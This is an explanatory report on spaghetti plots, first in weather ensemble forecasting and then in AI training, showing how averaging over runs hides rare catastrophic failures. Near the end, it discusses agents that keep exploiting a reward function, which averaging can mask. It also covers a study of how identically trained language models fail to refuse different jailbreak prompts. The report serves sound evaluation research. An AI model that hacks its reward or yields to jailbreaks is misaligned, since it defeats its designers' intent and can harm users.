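# Plotting every run instead of the mean: can spaghetti plots expose rare catastrophic outcomes in AI training and testing?

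## What is a spaghetti plot, and why do weather forecasters draw one?

A spaghetti plot is a chart that draws one line for every member of a group. Weather forecasters use it to compare many forecasts for the same day. The lines run close together where the forecasts agree and spread into a tangle where they disagree, which gives the plot its name. The usual alternative is to plot the average of the forecasts, which makes a cleaner picture but barely shows a violent storm that appears in only one forecast out of fifty.

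People who train AI agents face a similar choice. After training the same system several times and testing it thousands of times, they can average the results or show every one. The choice matters most for catastrophic outcomes, meaning those so bad that a single occurrence matters whatever the average is. Meteorologists have worked with this problem daily since the early 1990s, so this report starts with their experience.

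### Why forecasters run an ensemble

The big weather centres used to produce each medium-range forecast, which looks up to about two weeks ahead, by running their best computer model once from their best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, recalls the arguments when he and his colleagues wanted to change this at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Their opponents held that useful single forecasts were possible within the two-week limit, so most of the resources should go into making the single forecast as good as possible.

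Palmer replied that the two-week limit is an average. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state grow, and how fast they grow depends on that state. If the state X changes according to dX/dt = F(X), a small error δX changes according to dδX/dt = (dF/dX) δX, and dF/dX depends on X because F is nonlinear. Occasionally the error grows so fast that the forecast goes badly wrong long before the two weeks are up. His example is the storm of October 1987, which struck southern England after forecasters had failed to predict it. He argues that a better model does not prevent such failures and may make them worse, because it reproduces the underlying instability more faithfully.

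So forecasters now run the model many times. The resulting set of forecasts of the same weather is called an ensemble, and each forecast in it is a member. The members start from slightly different conditions or use slightly different models. In *25 years of ensemble forecasting at ECMWF*, Buizza and Richardson (2017) call the idea very simple. Forecasters make several forecasts that allow for the known uncertainties, then use them to estimate the range of outcomes and the probability of each. ECMWF and its American counterpart, the National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), both began doing this operationally in 1992. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, the centre's current system has 50 members with slightly altered starting states and model physics, plus an unaltered one called the control. The guide warns forecasters against treating the control as the "real" forecast,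 because it is only one of the 51 members.

A forecaster with 51 forecasts has to decide what to do with them. Palmer faced this problem in the 1980s at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, where his team had seven monthly forecasts started twelve hours apart. One published suggestion was to average them. Averaging reduces the typical error because it removes detail that differs between the forecasts. But it also removes extreme events that are hard to predict, and Palmer points out that these are the ones users need warning about. His team instead sorted the seven forecasts into clusters and issued probabilities.

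The number of ensemble members a centre needs depends on what it wants from the ensemble. Buizza and Richardson report that about ten are enough for a good average. Going from ten to fifty clearly improves the forecast probabilities. Going beyond fifty adds little on average, but can still make a detectable difference for rare events.

### Two charts from the same members

A mean-spread diagram uses contour lines to show the mean of the 51 members at each point on the map and, usually, shading to show their spread, measured as the standard deviation (how far values typically lie from their mean). *Mean and Spread*, a training guide from the US University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), gives the example of a mean pressure of 1000 hectopascals (hPa, the usual unit of air pressure) with a spread of 7 hPa. If the members follow a bell curve, about 68% of them lie between 993 and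 1007 hPa. The diagram does not show outliers or clusters.

To draw a spaghetti plot, a forecaster chooses one value, such as a pressure of 990 hPa. The computer finds the line along which the pressure equals 990 hPa in each forecast run, and draws all of these lines on one map. Readers can get a rough probability by counting lines. In an example from UCAR's *Spaghetti Maps*, 8 of 24 lines pass north of a marked place, which gives a 33% chance that the contour will lie north of it.

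The mean is still a useful forecast. ECMWF's *Medium Range Forecasting* states that beyond the first few days the mean is generally more accurate than the control, especially for pressure and temperature, and that it changes less from one day's forecast to the next. It is probably the best single forecast of roughly how warm next Thursday will be. It works less well for small, intense weather features whose position is uncertain.

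### Five storms that average to a shallow dip

Suppose an ensemble has five members, and each predicts a severe storm with a central pressure of 960 hPa against a background of 1010 hPa. The predictions differ only in the storm's location.

| | Spot A | Spot B | Spot C | Spot D | Spot E | Lowest pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 960 | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 | 960 |
| Member 2 | 1010 | 960 | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 | 960 |
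| Member 3 | 1010 | 1010 | 960 | 1010 | 1010 | 960 |
| Member 4 | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 | 960 | 1010 | 960 |
| Member 5 | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 | 960 | 960 |
| Mean | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

At every spot the mean is (960 + 4 × 1010) / 5 = 1000 hPa. Averaging has turned a storm 50 hPa deep into a dip 10 hPa deep and five times as wide. Strong winds come from steep pressure differences, so the averaged chart suggests light winds, although all five members predict a gale. ECMWF's *Basic ensemble Products* warns forecasters about this situation. Another ECMWF guide, *Ensemble mean and ensemble spread*, adds that where members differ widely, the mean may not correspond to any possible state of the atmosphere.

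The spread does give some warning. The standard deviation at each spot is √((40² + 4 × 10²) / 5) = 20 hPa, which is large, so the map would be brightly coloured. But an ensemble in which member 1 has 960 hPa at all five spots and the other four members have 1010 hPa everywhere would also have a mean of 1000 hPa and a standard deviation of 20 hPa at every spot. The two mean-spread diagrams would be identical, even though every member of the first ensemble has a storm and only its location is in doubt, while the second ensemble shows a one-in-five chance of an enormous storm and otherwise no storm. A spaghetti plot of the 980 hPa contour would distinguish them, because the first ensemble would produce five small loops in different places and the second would produce one big loop.

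Real forecasts behave similarly. UCAR reproduces a map of Hurricane Sandy forecasts in which the storm's lowest pressure ranged from 948 to 968 hPa across the members. In the map of the mean, the lowest pressure was between 968 and 972 hPa, higher than in nearly every member.

### The 5640-metre contour

The standard American teaching example plots the 500 hPa height, the altitude at which air pressure has dropped to 500 hPa, roughly half its value at sea level. Where a contour of that height dips towards the equator, there is a trough, a zone of low pressure aloft that often brings unsettled weather. NCEP drew the 5640-metre contour across the United States for every member of one of its ensembles, with the contour of the mean in bold black on top. According to UCAR's *Ensembles Lessons*, NCEP made the forecast on 19 November 2001 for 22 November.

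The bold line is smoother than any of the thin ones because averaging has removed the bends on which the members disagree. Off the East Coast, three members cluster around a deep, slow-moving trough, and another five around a shallower, faster one. The two clusters imply different weather on the coast, and a forecaster who had only the mean would see a compromise between them. How to group the lines is a matter of judgement, though. *Introduction to Ensemble Prediction*, a training webcast, divides the same forecast's eleven lines into three deep troughs, four moderate ones and four weak ones.

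The spaghetti plot is misleading on the West Coast, where its thin lines lie close together even though the mean-spread diagram shows large disagreement. The lines are close because the height changes steeply from north to south. The distance between two members' contours is roughly their difference in height divided by the gradient. If two members differ by 60 metres, their contours lie 100 kilometres apart where the height changes by 60 metres every 100 kilometres, but 600 kilometres apart where the same change takes 600 kilometres. The disagreement looks six times as large in the second place, though it is the same in both. ECMWF warns that steep gradients can hide disagreement and that, where the gradient is weak, the lines can scatter widely even when the weather is highly predictable.

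A UCAR example that draws every contour of a 21-member ensemble at 60-metre intervals is unreadable. Forecasters therefore draw one or two contours from each member, occasionally three, and the chart omits everything the members predict at other values.

The standard advice from both NCEP and UCAR is to look at the mean-spread diagram before choosing which contour to draw. The forecaster finds the areas with the largest spread and picks a contour that crosses them. This is sensible, but it means that forecasters use the summary to choose what to plot in a chart that is supposed to show what the summary misses.

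The mean and standard deviation can hide a storm that appears in only one ensemble member. Suppose one member out of 51 has 960 hPa at some spot and the other fifty have 1010 hPa. The mean there is about 1009 hPa and the standard deviation about 7 hPa. The storm barely changes the mean. It does raise the standard deviation, but a forecaster would also see 7 hPa if all 51 members differed mildly, in a bell curve, with no storm in any of them. If the forecaster then follows the advice to draw a contour near the mean, say at 1008 hPa, the storm will show up as a loop, but so would a weak dip to 1005 hPa. To tell them apart, the forecaster has to think of drawing a much lower contour, such as 980 hPa. The webcast gives similar advice for rainfall, which is to check the contours for extreme amounts where the spread is large, even if the mean is low.

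### The storms of December 1999

Three storms killed several people and did billions of dollars of damage in Europe in December 1999. In *Storm Prediction over Europe using the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, Buizza and Hollingsworth (2002) counted how many of the 51 ensemble members had predicted each storm. For each member, they located the lowest pressure in the region and measured the error in its depth and position.

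The storm that hit Denmark and Germany on 3 and 4 December deepened from 996 to 961 hPa in twelve hours. In the forecasts that ECMWF started on 26 and 27 November, about a week ahead, only one member came within 10 hPa and 600 kilometres of it. Two members came within a looser margin of 20 hPa and 600 kilometres in the forecast of 28 November, and fifteen did in the forecast of 30 November, 84 hours before the storm peaked. The ensemble mean showed no sign of a storm on either of those dates. The centre's single high-resolution forecast wasn't much help either, because it had the storm nearly right on 28 November but made it far too weak over the next two days.

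The first of the two storms that crossed France after Christmas was smaller and faster, and the ensemble forecast it less well. Forty-eight hours ahead, six members had a low within 10 hPa of the storm's actual depth and 600 kilometres of its actual position, but none was within 300 kilometres. Another nineteen had a low of about the right depth in the region, but more than 600 kilometres from the storm's actual position. This ensemble is fairly similar to the five-member example above, and averaging its members would have the same effect.

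Buizza and Hollingsworth concluded that the mean may not be useful when extreme events threaten, and that forecasters should look at all the members. Two things limit how far this supports spaghetti plots. They picked storms that had happened, so their counts don't show how often fifteen members predict a storm that never arrives. Checking that requires comparing a long record of forecasts with observed weather. They also recommended a different display, the stamp map, which is a sheet of small charts with one complete chart per member. Like a spaghetti plot, it shows every member instead of the mean, but it does not lay the lines on top of each other.

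### What counts as a member in AI

Forecasters also draw a spaghetti plot without a map, called a plume diagram, which looks very much like a chart of AI training. It plots one line per member against time for a single place. The webcast shows one for air temperature near Philadelphia over 84 hours. The lines start together, spread to a range of 5°C after 36 hours because a cold front passes at different times in different members, and draw closer again once it has passed in all of them.

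In AI, an agent is a program that takes actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated road. A common way to train an agent is reinforcement learning, in which the program receives a numerical reward after its actions and adjusts itself to collect more. Three things can serve as the ensemble member.

In AI, the closest match to a member of a forecast ensemble is a training run, one complete execution of a training procedure that produces one model. Training involves random choices, including the starting weights (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the order of the training data. A number called the seed fixes those choices. If engineers change only the seed, they get a second run that starts slightly differently and follows its own course from there. A run's learning curve plots a measure of performance against training time, so ten runs with different seeds give ten curves.

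A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. It is more like one hour in a member's forecast than a separate member, because all the checkpoints of a run lie along the same line. But unlike a forecast hour, each checkpoint is also a working agent that somebody could test or use.

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task by a trained agent whose model stays fixed. Results can still vary between rollouts because the environment may contain chance events and many agents choose their actions partly at random. The return is the total reward an agent collects in one rollout, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. An agent that drives the same simulated route a thousand times produces a thousand rollouts and a thousand returns.

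Ten seeds with fifty checkpoints each and a hundred rollouts per checkpoint make 50,000 returns. A chart of the mean return with a shaded band, the counterpart of a mean-spread diagram, reduces them to fifty averages and fifty spreads. Drawing one learning curve per seed shows the differences between training runs. But every point on each curve is still an average over a hundred rollouts, which can hide one disastrous rollout as easily as the ensemble mean can hide a storm.

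## What does averaging over runs hide?

Suppose an engineer trains an agent 100 times, changing only the seed, and scores each finished agent. Ninety-seven agents score 900 and three score 0. The table below summarises these scores in several ways, and its right-hand column gives the same summaries for a case in which nothing went wrong.

| Summary | Three runs score 0 | All 100 runs score 900 |
|---|---|---|
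| Mean | 873 | 900 |
| Standard deviation | about 154 | 0 |
| Standard error of the mean | about 15 | 0 |
| Interquartile mean | 900 | 900 |
| 5th percentile | 900 | 900 |
| Average of the worst five runs | 360 | 900 |
| Minimum | 0 | 900 |

The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 154/10. It estimates how much the mean would typically vary if the engineer repeated the whole experiment. The interquartile mean is the average of the results left after dropping the top and bottom quarters. The 5th percentile is roughly the score of the fifth-worst run out of a hundred.

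The interquartile mean and the 5th percentile are the same in both columns, so someone who saw only these would not know that three agents were useless. The mean differs by only 3%, and most readers would guess that all the agents were slightly imperfect. A standard deviation of 154 looks more worrying but, as with the storm forecasts, milder differences can give the same mean and standard deviation. For example, half the runs could score 719 and the other half 1,027.

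### A band that leaves out the failures

Charts of AI training often show the mean with a shaded band of one standard deviation on either side. In the example, the band runs from 719 to 1,027. It excludes 0, which three agents scored, and includes scores above 900, which no agent reached.

This is not a quirk of the numbers. Suppose a fraction f of the runs score 0 and the rest all score the same positive value s. The mean is (1 − f)s. The variance is f × ((1 − f)s)² + (1 − f) × (fs)², which simplifies to f(1 − f)s², so the standard deviation is s√(f(1 − f)). The bottom of the band is above 0 when

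(1 − f)s > s√(f(1 − f)).

Squaring both sides and cancelling gives 1 − f > f, or f < ½. So the band leaves out the failures whenever fewer than half the runs fail. Similar algebra shows that the top of the band is then higher than the best run.

Drawing a wider band doesn't help much, because rarer failures lie more standard deviations below the mean. The distance is √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations, which is 5.7 when 3% of runs fail. A band of two standard deviations reaches the failures only if at least 20% of runs fail, and a band of three only if at least 10% do.

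In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained agents 100 times with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to swing a simulated pendulum upright. About 30% of the runs failed, with scores near 0, and the band of one standard deviation around the mean included none of them. The standard deviation describes a bell curve well, but a statistical test ruled out a bell curve for about two thirds of their results across 59 simulated control tasks and two algorithms.

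When runs either succeed or fail, the mean is mostly an indirect measure of how many failed. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a paper on using language models to design learning algorithms, has an example from Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an agent must drive a car out of a valley. A run either reaches the goal, scoring about −130, or fails and scores exactly −200. Three runs of one program had a mean of −178.6 because two of them happened to fail. Ten runs of the same program had a mean of −144.9. The paper also reports that eight of the ten reached the goal, which is much clearer than the mean.

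### Averaging at each moment of training

Learning curves have a further problem because researchers usually average them separately at each time step. Suppose ten runs start at 900. Run 1 suddenly drops to 0 after 100,000 steps and stays there, run 2 does the same after 200,000 steps, and so on until run 10 drops after a million.

| Training steps | Runs that have collapsed | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
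|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 200,000 | 2 | 720 | 900 | 900 |
| 400,000 | 4 | 540 | 900 | 600 |
| 500,000 | 5 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 600,000 | 6 | 360 | 0 | 300 |
| 800,000 | 8 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No run declined gradually, but the mean does, falling by 90 every 100,000 steps. With more runs, its decline would look even smoother. An engineer who saw only the mean might look for a gradual cause instead of checking what happened just before each collapse.

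Averaging hides even more if the runs recover. Suppose each run climbs back to 900 after 100,000 steps, just as the next one collapses. From the first collapse until the last recovery, one run in ten is always at 0, so the mean stays at 810, the standard deviation at 270 and the interquartile mean at 900. Most people would take such a chart as evidence that training is stable, although every run has failed completely at some point.

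Psychologists ran into this problem long before AI researchers did. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of how neuroscientists interpret learning curves, the psychologist Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s that researchers must study "the actual individual as an individual". Averaging across animals hides how quickly many of them go from novice to expert. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, which is about learning to sort things by a rule, explains that participants may each discover the rule suddenly but at different times, so the group average rises gradually. It also cites a warning from the psychologist William Estes that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. The individual curves therefore can't be recovered from the mean alone.

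Averaging sometimes makes runs look less stable than they are. *How iteration order influences convergence and stability in deep learning* (2025) compares different orderings of the training steps. With one ordering, each run follows a steady path, but the paths differ greatly from seed to seed. An average with error bars would make these runs look erratic, so the paper plots each seed separately.

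A single curve can also mislead. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines performance against model size instead of training time. On some tasks, models trained from different seeds either succeed or fail, and the share that succeeds rises gradually with size. The most common result jumps abruptly at some size, so a researcher who trained one model of each size would probably report a sudden new ability. The mean changes more smoothly, and in this case it better reflects the gradual rise in the share of models that succeed.

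Tanaka and Mahmood's remedy is close to a spaghetti plot. They draw every learning curve faintly, rank the runs by their average performance over the whole of training, and highlight the actual runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These percentiles are a poor choice for showing rare catastrophic outcomes. With 97 good runs and three failures, the highlighted 5th-percentile run would be one that scored 900, and the failures would be among the faint lines. Tanaka and Mahmood also propose measuring variation as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the possible range. In the example, that gap would be zero. They wanted a measure that one odd run could not distort, which makes sense for ordinary variation but not for rare disasters.

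### Confidence intervals and tolerance intervals

The shaded band on a training chart is often a confidence interval for the mean, which is easy to misread as the range in which most runs fall. The usual 95% interval is about the mean plus or minus two standard errors, which in the example gives 842 to 904. If the engineer repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true mean.

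More runs give a more precise estimate of the mean, so this interval narrows. With 10,000 runs and the same 3% failure rate, it would shrink to 870–876. Three hundred agents would have failed, and no run's score, good or bad, would fall inside the interval.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends describing the runs themselves with the standard deviation or a tolerance interval, which is a range that, with a chosen level of confidence, contains the scores of a chosen share of all the agents the algorithm could produce. If the scores of all those agents were known, cutting off 5% at each end would leave the middle 90%, but a researcher with only 100 runs has to cut off less in case the sample is unrepresentative.

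The binomial distribution determines how much less. On average, ten out of 100 runs fall in the outer 10% of the population. The chance that at least five do is 97.6%, and the chance that at least six do is 94.2%, so the engineer uses five for 95% confidence. Splitting the five evenly between the two ends puts the lower limit halfway between the second-worst and third-worst runs. Both scored 0, so the tolerance interval runs from 0 to 900 and includes the failures.

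But whether the tolerance interval includes the failures also depends on the number of runs. With 1,000 runs and 30 failures, the same calculation puts the lower limit at about the 42nd-worst run, which scored 900, so the interval is now 900 to 900. Unlike a confidence interval, a tolerance interval approaches the true range of the middle 90% as runs accumulate, and failures that make up only 3% of the population lie outside that range. The interval included them at 100 runs only because of its safety margin. To include them however many runs there are, the engineer would have to choose an interval for more than the middle 94%.

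### Comparing algorithms or judging agents

The best-known advice on reporting results seems to steer researchers away from showing failures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean because extreme runs have little effect on it.

Researchers often compare algorithms on dozens of Atari games using only three to ten training runs per game, because more would take too much computing time. Five runs on each of more than 50 games can take over 1,000 days on a graphics processor. To find out how much published results depended on luck, Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 games, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs. The median score across games, which papers commonly reported, varied so much between samples that an algorithm may have been better than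 one ranked above it in published results. Estimating the median precisely took 50 to 100 runs. The interquartile mean, calculated over all runs on all games together, varied much less.

They also recommend performance profiles, which retain more of the data. A performance profile is a curve that shows, for each score τ, the share of runs that did better than τ. With M tasks and N runs on each, its height is

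F(τ) = (number of runs scoring above τ) / (M × N).

In the example, the profile is at 97% for every τ from 0 up to 900, where it drops to zero. The three failures appear as a gap between the start of the curve and 100%. If this task is one of 26 and all the runs on the other tasks score above 0, the gap shrinks to 3 in 2,600, or about 0.1%, which is too small to see on a chart. Agarwal and colleagues rightly consider it an advantage for their purpose that a single outlier can hardly move the curve.

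Patterson and colleagues argue that dropping the worst runs ignores an algorithm's shortcomings when those runs are part of how it behaves. They tested DQN, the algorithm that made deep reinforcement learning famous on Atari games, and saw rare catastrophic failures in nearly every environment. In Lunar Lander, where the agent should land a spacecraft, some agents flew away. In Cliff World, a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately, every time. They advise researchers to consider plotting individual runs, and to report tolerance intervals if each agent's behaviour matters. They also warn against discarding a run because its training broke down, or replacing it with one from a new seed.

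I̶n practice the two sides disagree less than this suggests.

Patterson and colleagues accept the interquartile mean for large collections of tasks, where some games are trivial and others nearly impossible. They report that its proposers told them this was the intended use. Agarwal and colleagues ask researchers to publish the results of every run.

Agarwal and colleagues want to know which of two algorithms does better across a benchmark, and whether a fresh set of runs would give the same answer. A freak result makes both harder to judge. But someone who plans to train one agent and use it needs to know what that agent might do, so a 3% chance of total failure may be the most important fact about the algorithm. The danger is that people will use a chart made for comparing algorithms to judge what a single agent might do.

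Averaging could easily hide bad runs in safety research. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) studies agents that collect reward in ways their designers did not intend. For one set of comparisons, it uses nine seeds, drops the two best and two worst results at each point in training, and averages the middle five, because the results are heavy-tailed or fall into two groups. Two of the nine agents could keep exploiting the reward until the end of training without affecting the curve, although this kind of averaging is a reasonable way to test whether a method beats other methods. Because the runs are ranked again at each point, the five included in the average can also change during training.

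I think failed training runs mostly don't matter when training takes place in a simulator and the failures are as obvious as a score of 0, because engineers can throw them away. The three bad runs waste 3% of the computing budget and harm nobody.

The reply fails if the agent learns while it is at work, as a warehouse robot might, or if the score does not show what is wrong with the agent.

### Measuring the worst outcomes

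*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes a set of measures that keep the convenience of a single number without discarding the failures. They cover variation across time within a training run, across training runs, and across rollouts of one trained agent. For each kind of variation, there are measures of both the width of the distribution and its lower tail, meaning the worst few outcomes.

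| Variation | Width | Lower tail |
|---|---|---|
| Across time, within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes between evaluations, in a sliding window | CVaR of the changes between evaluations; CVaR of drawdown |
| Across training runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing each curve | CVaR of the runs' final performance |
| Across rollouts of a trained agent | Interquartile range of the rollouts' scores | CVaR of the rollouts' scores |

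The interquartile range is the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It is zero in the example, which is why the table has its last column. Within a training run, Chan and colleagues calculate it from changes in performance instead of performance itself, so that steady improvement does not count as instability.

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, comes from finance and is the average of the worst outcomes. For a chosen fraction α, such as 5%, they define it as

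CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where E means the average and VaR_α(X), the value at risk, is the score at the α-quantile, here the 5th percentile.

Taken literally, this formula goes wrong in the example. The 5th percentile is 900, and every run scored 900 or less, so the "worst 5%" includes all 100 runs and the answer is 873, the ordinary mean. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall*, give a version that handles ties by subtracting the excess. Writing q for the value at risk, and measuring scores instead of financial losses, it is

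CVaR_α(X) = (E[X; X ≤ q] − q × (P(X ≤ q) − α)) / α,

where E[X; X ≤ q] counts outcomes above q as zero. This gives (873 − 900 × 0.95) / 0.05 = 360, which is the average of the worst five runs.

Ties like this are likely wherever successful agents all reach the maximum score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting worst-case and tail measures for safety-critical tasks, but it also uses the simple definition, so anyone who copies that definition should check for ties.

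The corrected CVaR is still an average, and it depends heavily on α. In the example, it is 0 for the worst 3% of runs, 360 for the worst 5% and 630 for the worst 10%. A value of 360 could also come from five mediocre agents that each scored 360, so the engineer still has to look at the runs to tell these cases apart.

Drawdown measures how far performance has fallen from its best level so far. If R_t is the performance at time t, the drawdown at time T is

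R_T − max_{t<T} R_t.

Suppose a run falls from 900 to 0 in ninety steps of 10 points each. Its drawdown is −900, but a measure of sudden drops would barely register it because no single change is worse than −10. Drawdown also exposes the ten runs that collapsed and recovered one after another. Each has a drawdown of −900, even though their mean was flat for almost all of training.

Chan and colleagues applied their measures to five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 training runs per task and 30 rollouts of each finished agent. The two algorithms with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, did relatively poorly on both the width and the lower tail of the distribution across rollouts. To combine results across tasks, they ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks. A rank shows which algorithm did worst but not how badly, so this step could again hide a catastrophe.

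*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compares reward schemes for agents trained to defend simulated computer networks, by counting how many machines the attacker controlled. Each setting had 25 training runs, and each final agent was tested for 1,000 episodes. In one simulator, agents given a simple reward for keeping the network clean allowed 1.29 compromised machines on average, against 1.41 for agents given the simulator's standard reward. In the worst 5% of outcomes, the simple reward did worse, with 3.11 machines against 2.02. Anyone choosing by the average in that simulator would have picked the agents with the worse failures. In the other simulator, the simple reward did better on both measures, and Bates and colleagues recommend it overall.

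## How differently do training runs turn out when only the seed changes?

Results in reinforcement learning depend heavily on the random seed. An engineer can train two agents with the same program and settings, change only the seed, and get one agent that works and another that does nothing useful. Scores vary less between seeds in other kinds of training, but two models with the same score can still fail in different cases.

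### Ten runs that looked like two algorithms

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah ten times with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves were so far apart that they seemed to come from two different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). Many papers at the time averaged five runs or fewer, so some of the improvements they reported may have been luck.

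When some runs fail outright, two groups of runs that differ only in seed can easily have very different averages. Suppose three of ten runs score 0 and seven score 900. If a researcher divides them at random into two groups of five, all three failures land in the same group one time in six. That group then averages 360, while the other averages 900. There are 126 possible splits, so a researcher who tries several can end up with a misleading one, deliberately or not.

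The effect of the seed depends on the task. Henderson and colleagues ran PPO five times on HalfCheetah and put the 95% confidence interval for the average score at 1,920 to 4,165. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the interval was only 2,589 to 2,847.

A failure rate of three runs in ten is realistic. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) describes training an agent to balance a pendulum, one of the simplest standard tasks. He plotted ten runs, which differed only in their seed, as separate lines. Seven worked and three failed, a failure rate that he says "counts as working".

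Irpan's explanation is that the agent collects its own training data. An agent that stumbles on good actions early learns from them and collects better examples, but one that finds none keeps training on useless examples and can settle into doing nothing. In supervised learning, a model learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers, so a bad start doesn't make the data worse.

Henderson and colleagues also complained that some papers reported only the best few of their runs. Some papers still do this. *SPIRE* (Zhou, Garg and colleagues, 2024), for example, compares ways of teaching a robot arm to do long tasks such as making coffee, and its main chart shows the best of five seeds for each method. If 30% of a method's runs failed, all five would fail only 0.3⁵ of the time, so about one such chart in 400 would show a failure. The chart fairly represents the robot a laboratory would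 end up using, since the laboratory would pick the best one, but it doesn't show how many of the other runs failed.

### A hundred runs on each of 59 tasks

Ten runs give only a rough idea of how results vary. Tanaka and Mahmood trained both PPO and SAC a hundred times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, for a total of 11,800 runs. PPO failed in 30% of its runs on the pendulum task, which matches the rate Irpan found, although he used a different algorithm and a different version of the task.

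Some of the score distributions that were not bell curves had a single peak and a long tail on one side. Others had two separate peaks, so the average fell between them, where there were few or no runs.

Their chart highlights the actual runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so each bold line is the history of one agent. The usual alternative is to calculate the 5th percentile separately at each moment of training, which can produce a line that switches between runs and that no agent followed. On the pendulum task, the bold line at the 5th percentile is one of the failed runs, so the failure is hard to miss.

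Two features of the chart make it less suitable for spotting catastrophes. First, it ranks runs by their average return over the whole of training, not by how well the finished agent performs. A run that scores 900 for nine tenths of training and then collapses to 0 averages 810. A run that scores 0 for the first half and 900 from then on averages 450, so it ranks much lower, although it is the only one of the two that ends with a working agent. Second, Tanaka and Mahmood divide each curve into 100 stretches and average the returns within each. A PPO run lasts ten million steps and an attempt at a task lasts at most a thousand, so each point on a PPO curve averages at least a hundred attempts, and one disastrous attempt would barely move it.

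They compared algorithms using their measure of variation, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles as a share of the possible range. Besides PPO and SAC, they tested two newer algorithms, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The table covers the 48 tasks that all four algorithms attempted, each scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Algorithm | Average gap, whole of training | Average gap, last 100,000 steps | Tasks where even the 95th percentile run scored below 200 |
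|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29% | 33% | 26 of 48 |
| SAC | 20% | 25% | 24 of 48 |
| TD-MPC | 12% | 11% | 17 of 48 |
| TD-MPC2 | 18% | 17% | 19 of 48 |

The gaps in the table are averages over 21 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out the other 27 because at least one algorithm failed on them in nearly every run, and runs that all fail have very similar results. A small gap therefore doesn't by itself show that an algorithm performs well. For PPO and SAC, the variation was larger at the end of training than over the whole of it, so it doesn't come only from some runs learning more slowly than others.

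An algorithm that performs better can still vary almost as much from seed to seed. Tanaka and Mahmood compared DQN with Rainbow, an improved version of it, on five Atari games, again with 100 runs each. Rainbow's near-worst runs generally beat DQN's near-best ones, but its average gap was still 14%, compared with 17% for DQN. One design change, rescaling the signals inside the neural network, brought PPO's runs closer together but did little for SAC.

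Supervised learning was much steadier. Tanaka and Mahmood trained one network to recognise handwritten digits, another to classify small photographs, and a third to locate objects in pictures, each 100 times. The gap was never more than 5%, and no run collapsed. They suggest 5% as a reasonable target for reinforcement learning, but even TD-MPC's gap is much larger than that.

But a classifier's accuracy is itself an average over thousands of test images. Two classifiers that are each right 95% of the time may misclassify the same images or completely different ones, and their learning curves would look the same in both cases.

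### Language models that fail on different prompts

Developers usually pretrain a language model to predict text, which takes most of the computing time, and then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether two models with the same data and the same safety training fail on the same prompts.

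Chang and colleagues started with 75 small language models from a public collection, each with one billion parameters. The models cover 25 data recipes, or selections of training text, with three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in the seed. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models. They then tested every model on 3,212 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, collecting 20 responses to each prompt and recording how often the model failed to refuse.

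This gives every model a list of 3,212 failure rates, and the correlation between two lists shows how far two models fail on the same prompts. Twenty responses per prompt give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues divided the measured correlation r by a term for the noise:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρₐ × ρᵦ).

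Here ρₐ and ρᵦ are the reliabilities of the two lists, estimated by comparing each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones.

| What the two models have in common | Average correlation | Chance that a prompt that nearly always works on one also does on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Same data, different pretraining run | 0.811 | 60.9% |
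| Different data, different pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed the pattern of failures a lot, and changing the data as well changed it only slightly more. This order held for all 25 recipes. Measured by squared correlation, one model's failure rates account for about 97% of the variation between prompts in a model from the same pretraining run, but only about 66% in a model from another run on the same data.

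The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in overall failure rate between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough, and the 95% interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%. But the data recipe clearly matters more for how often a model fails than for where it fails.

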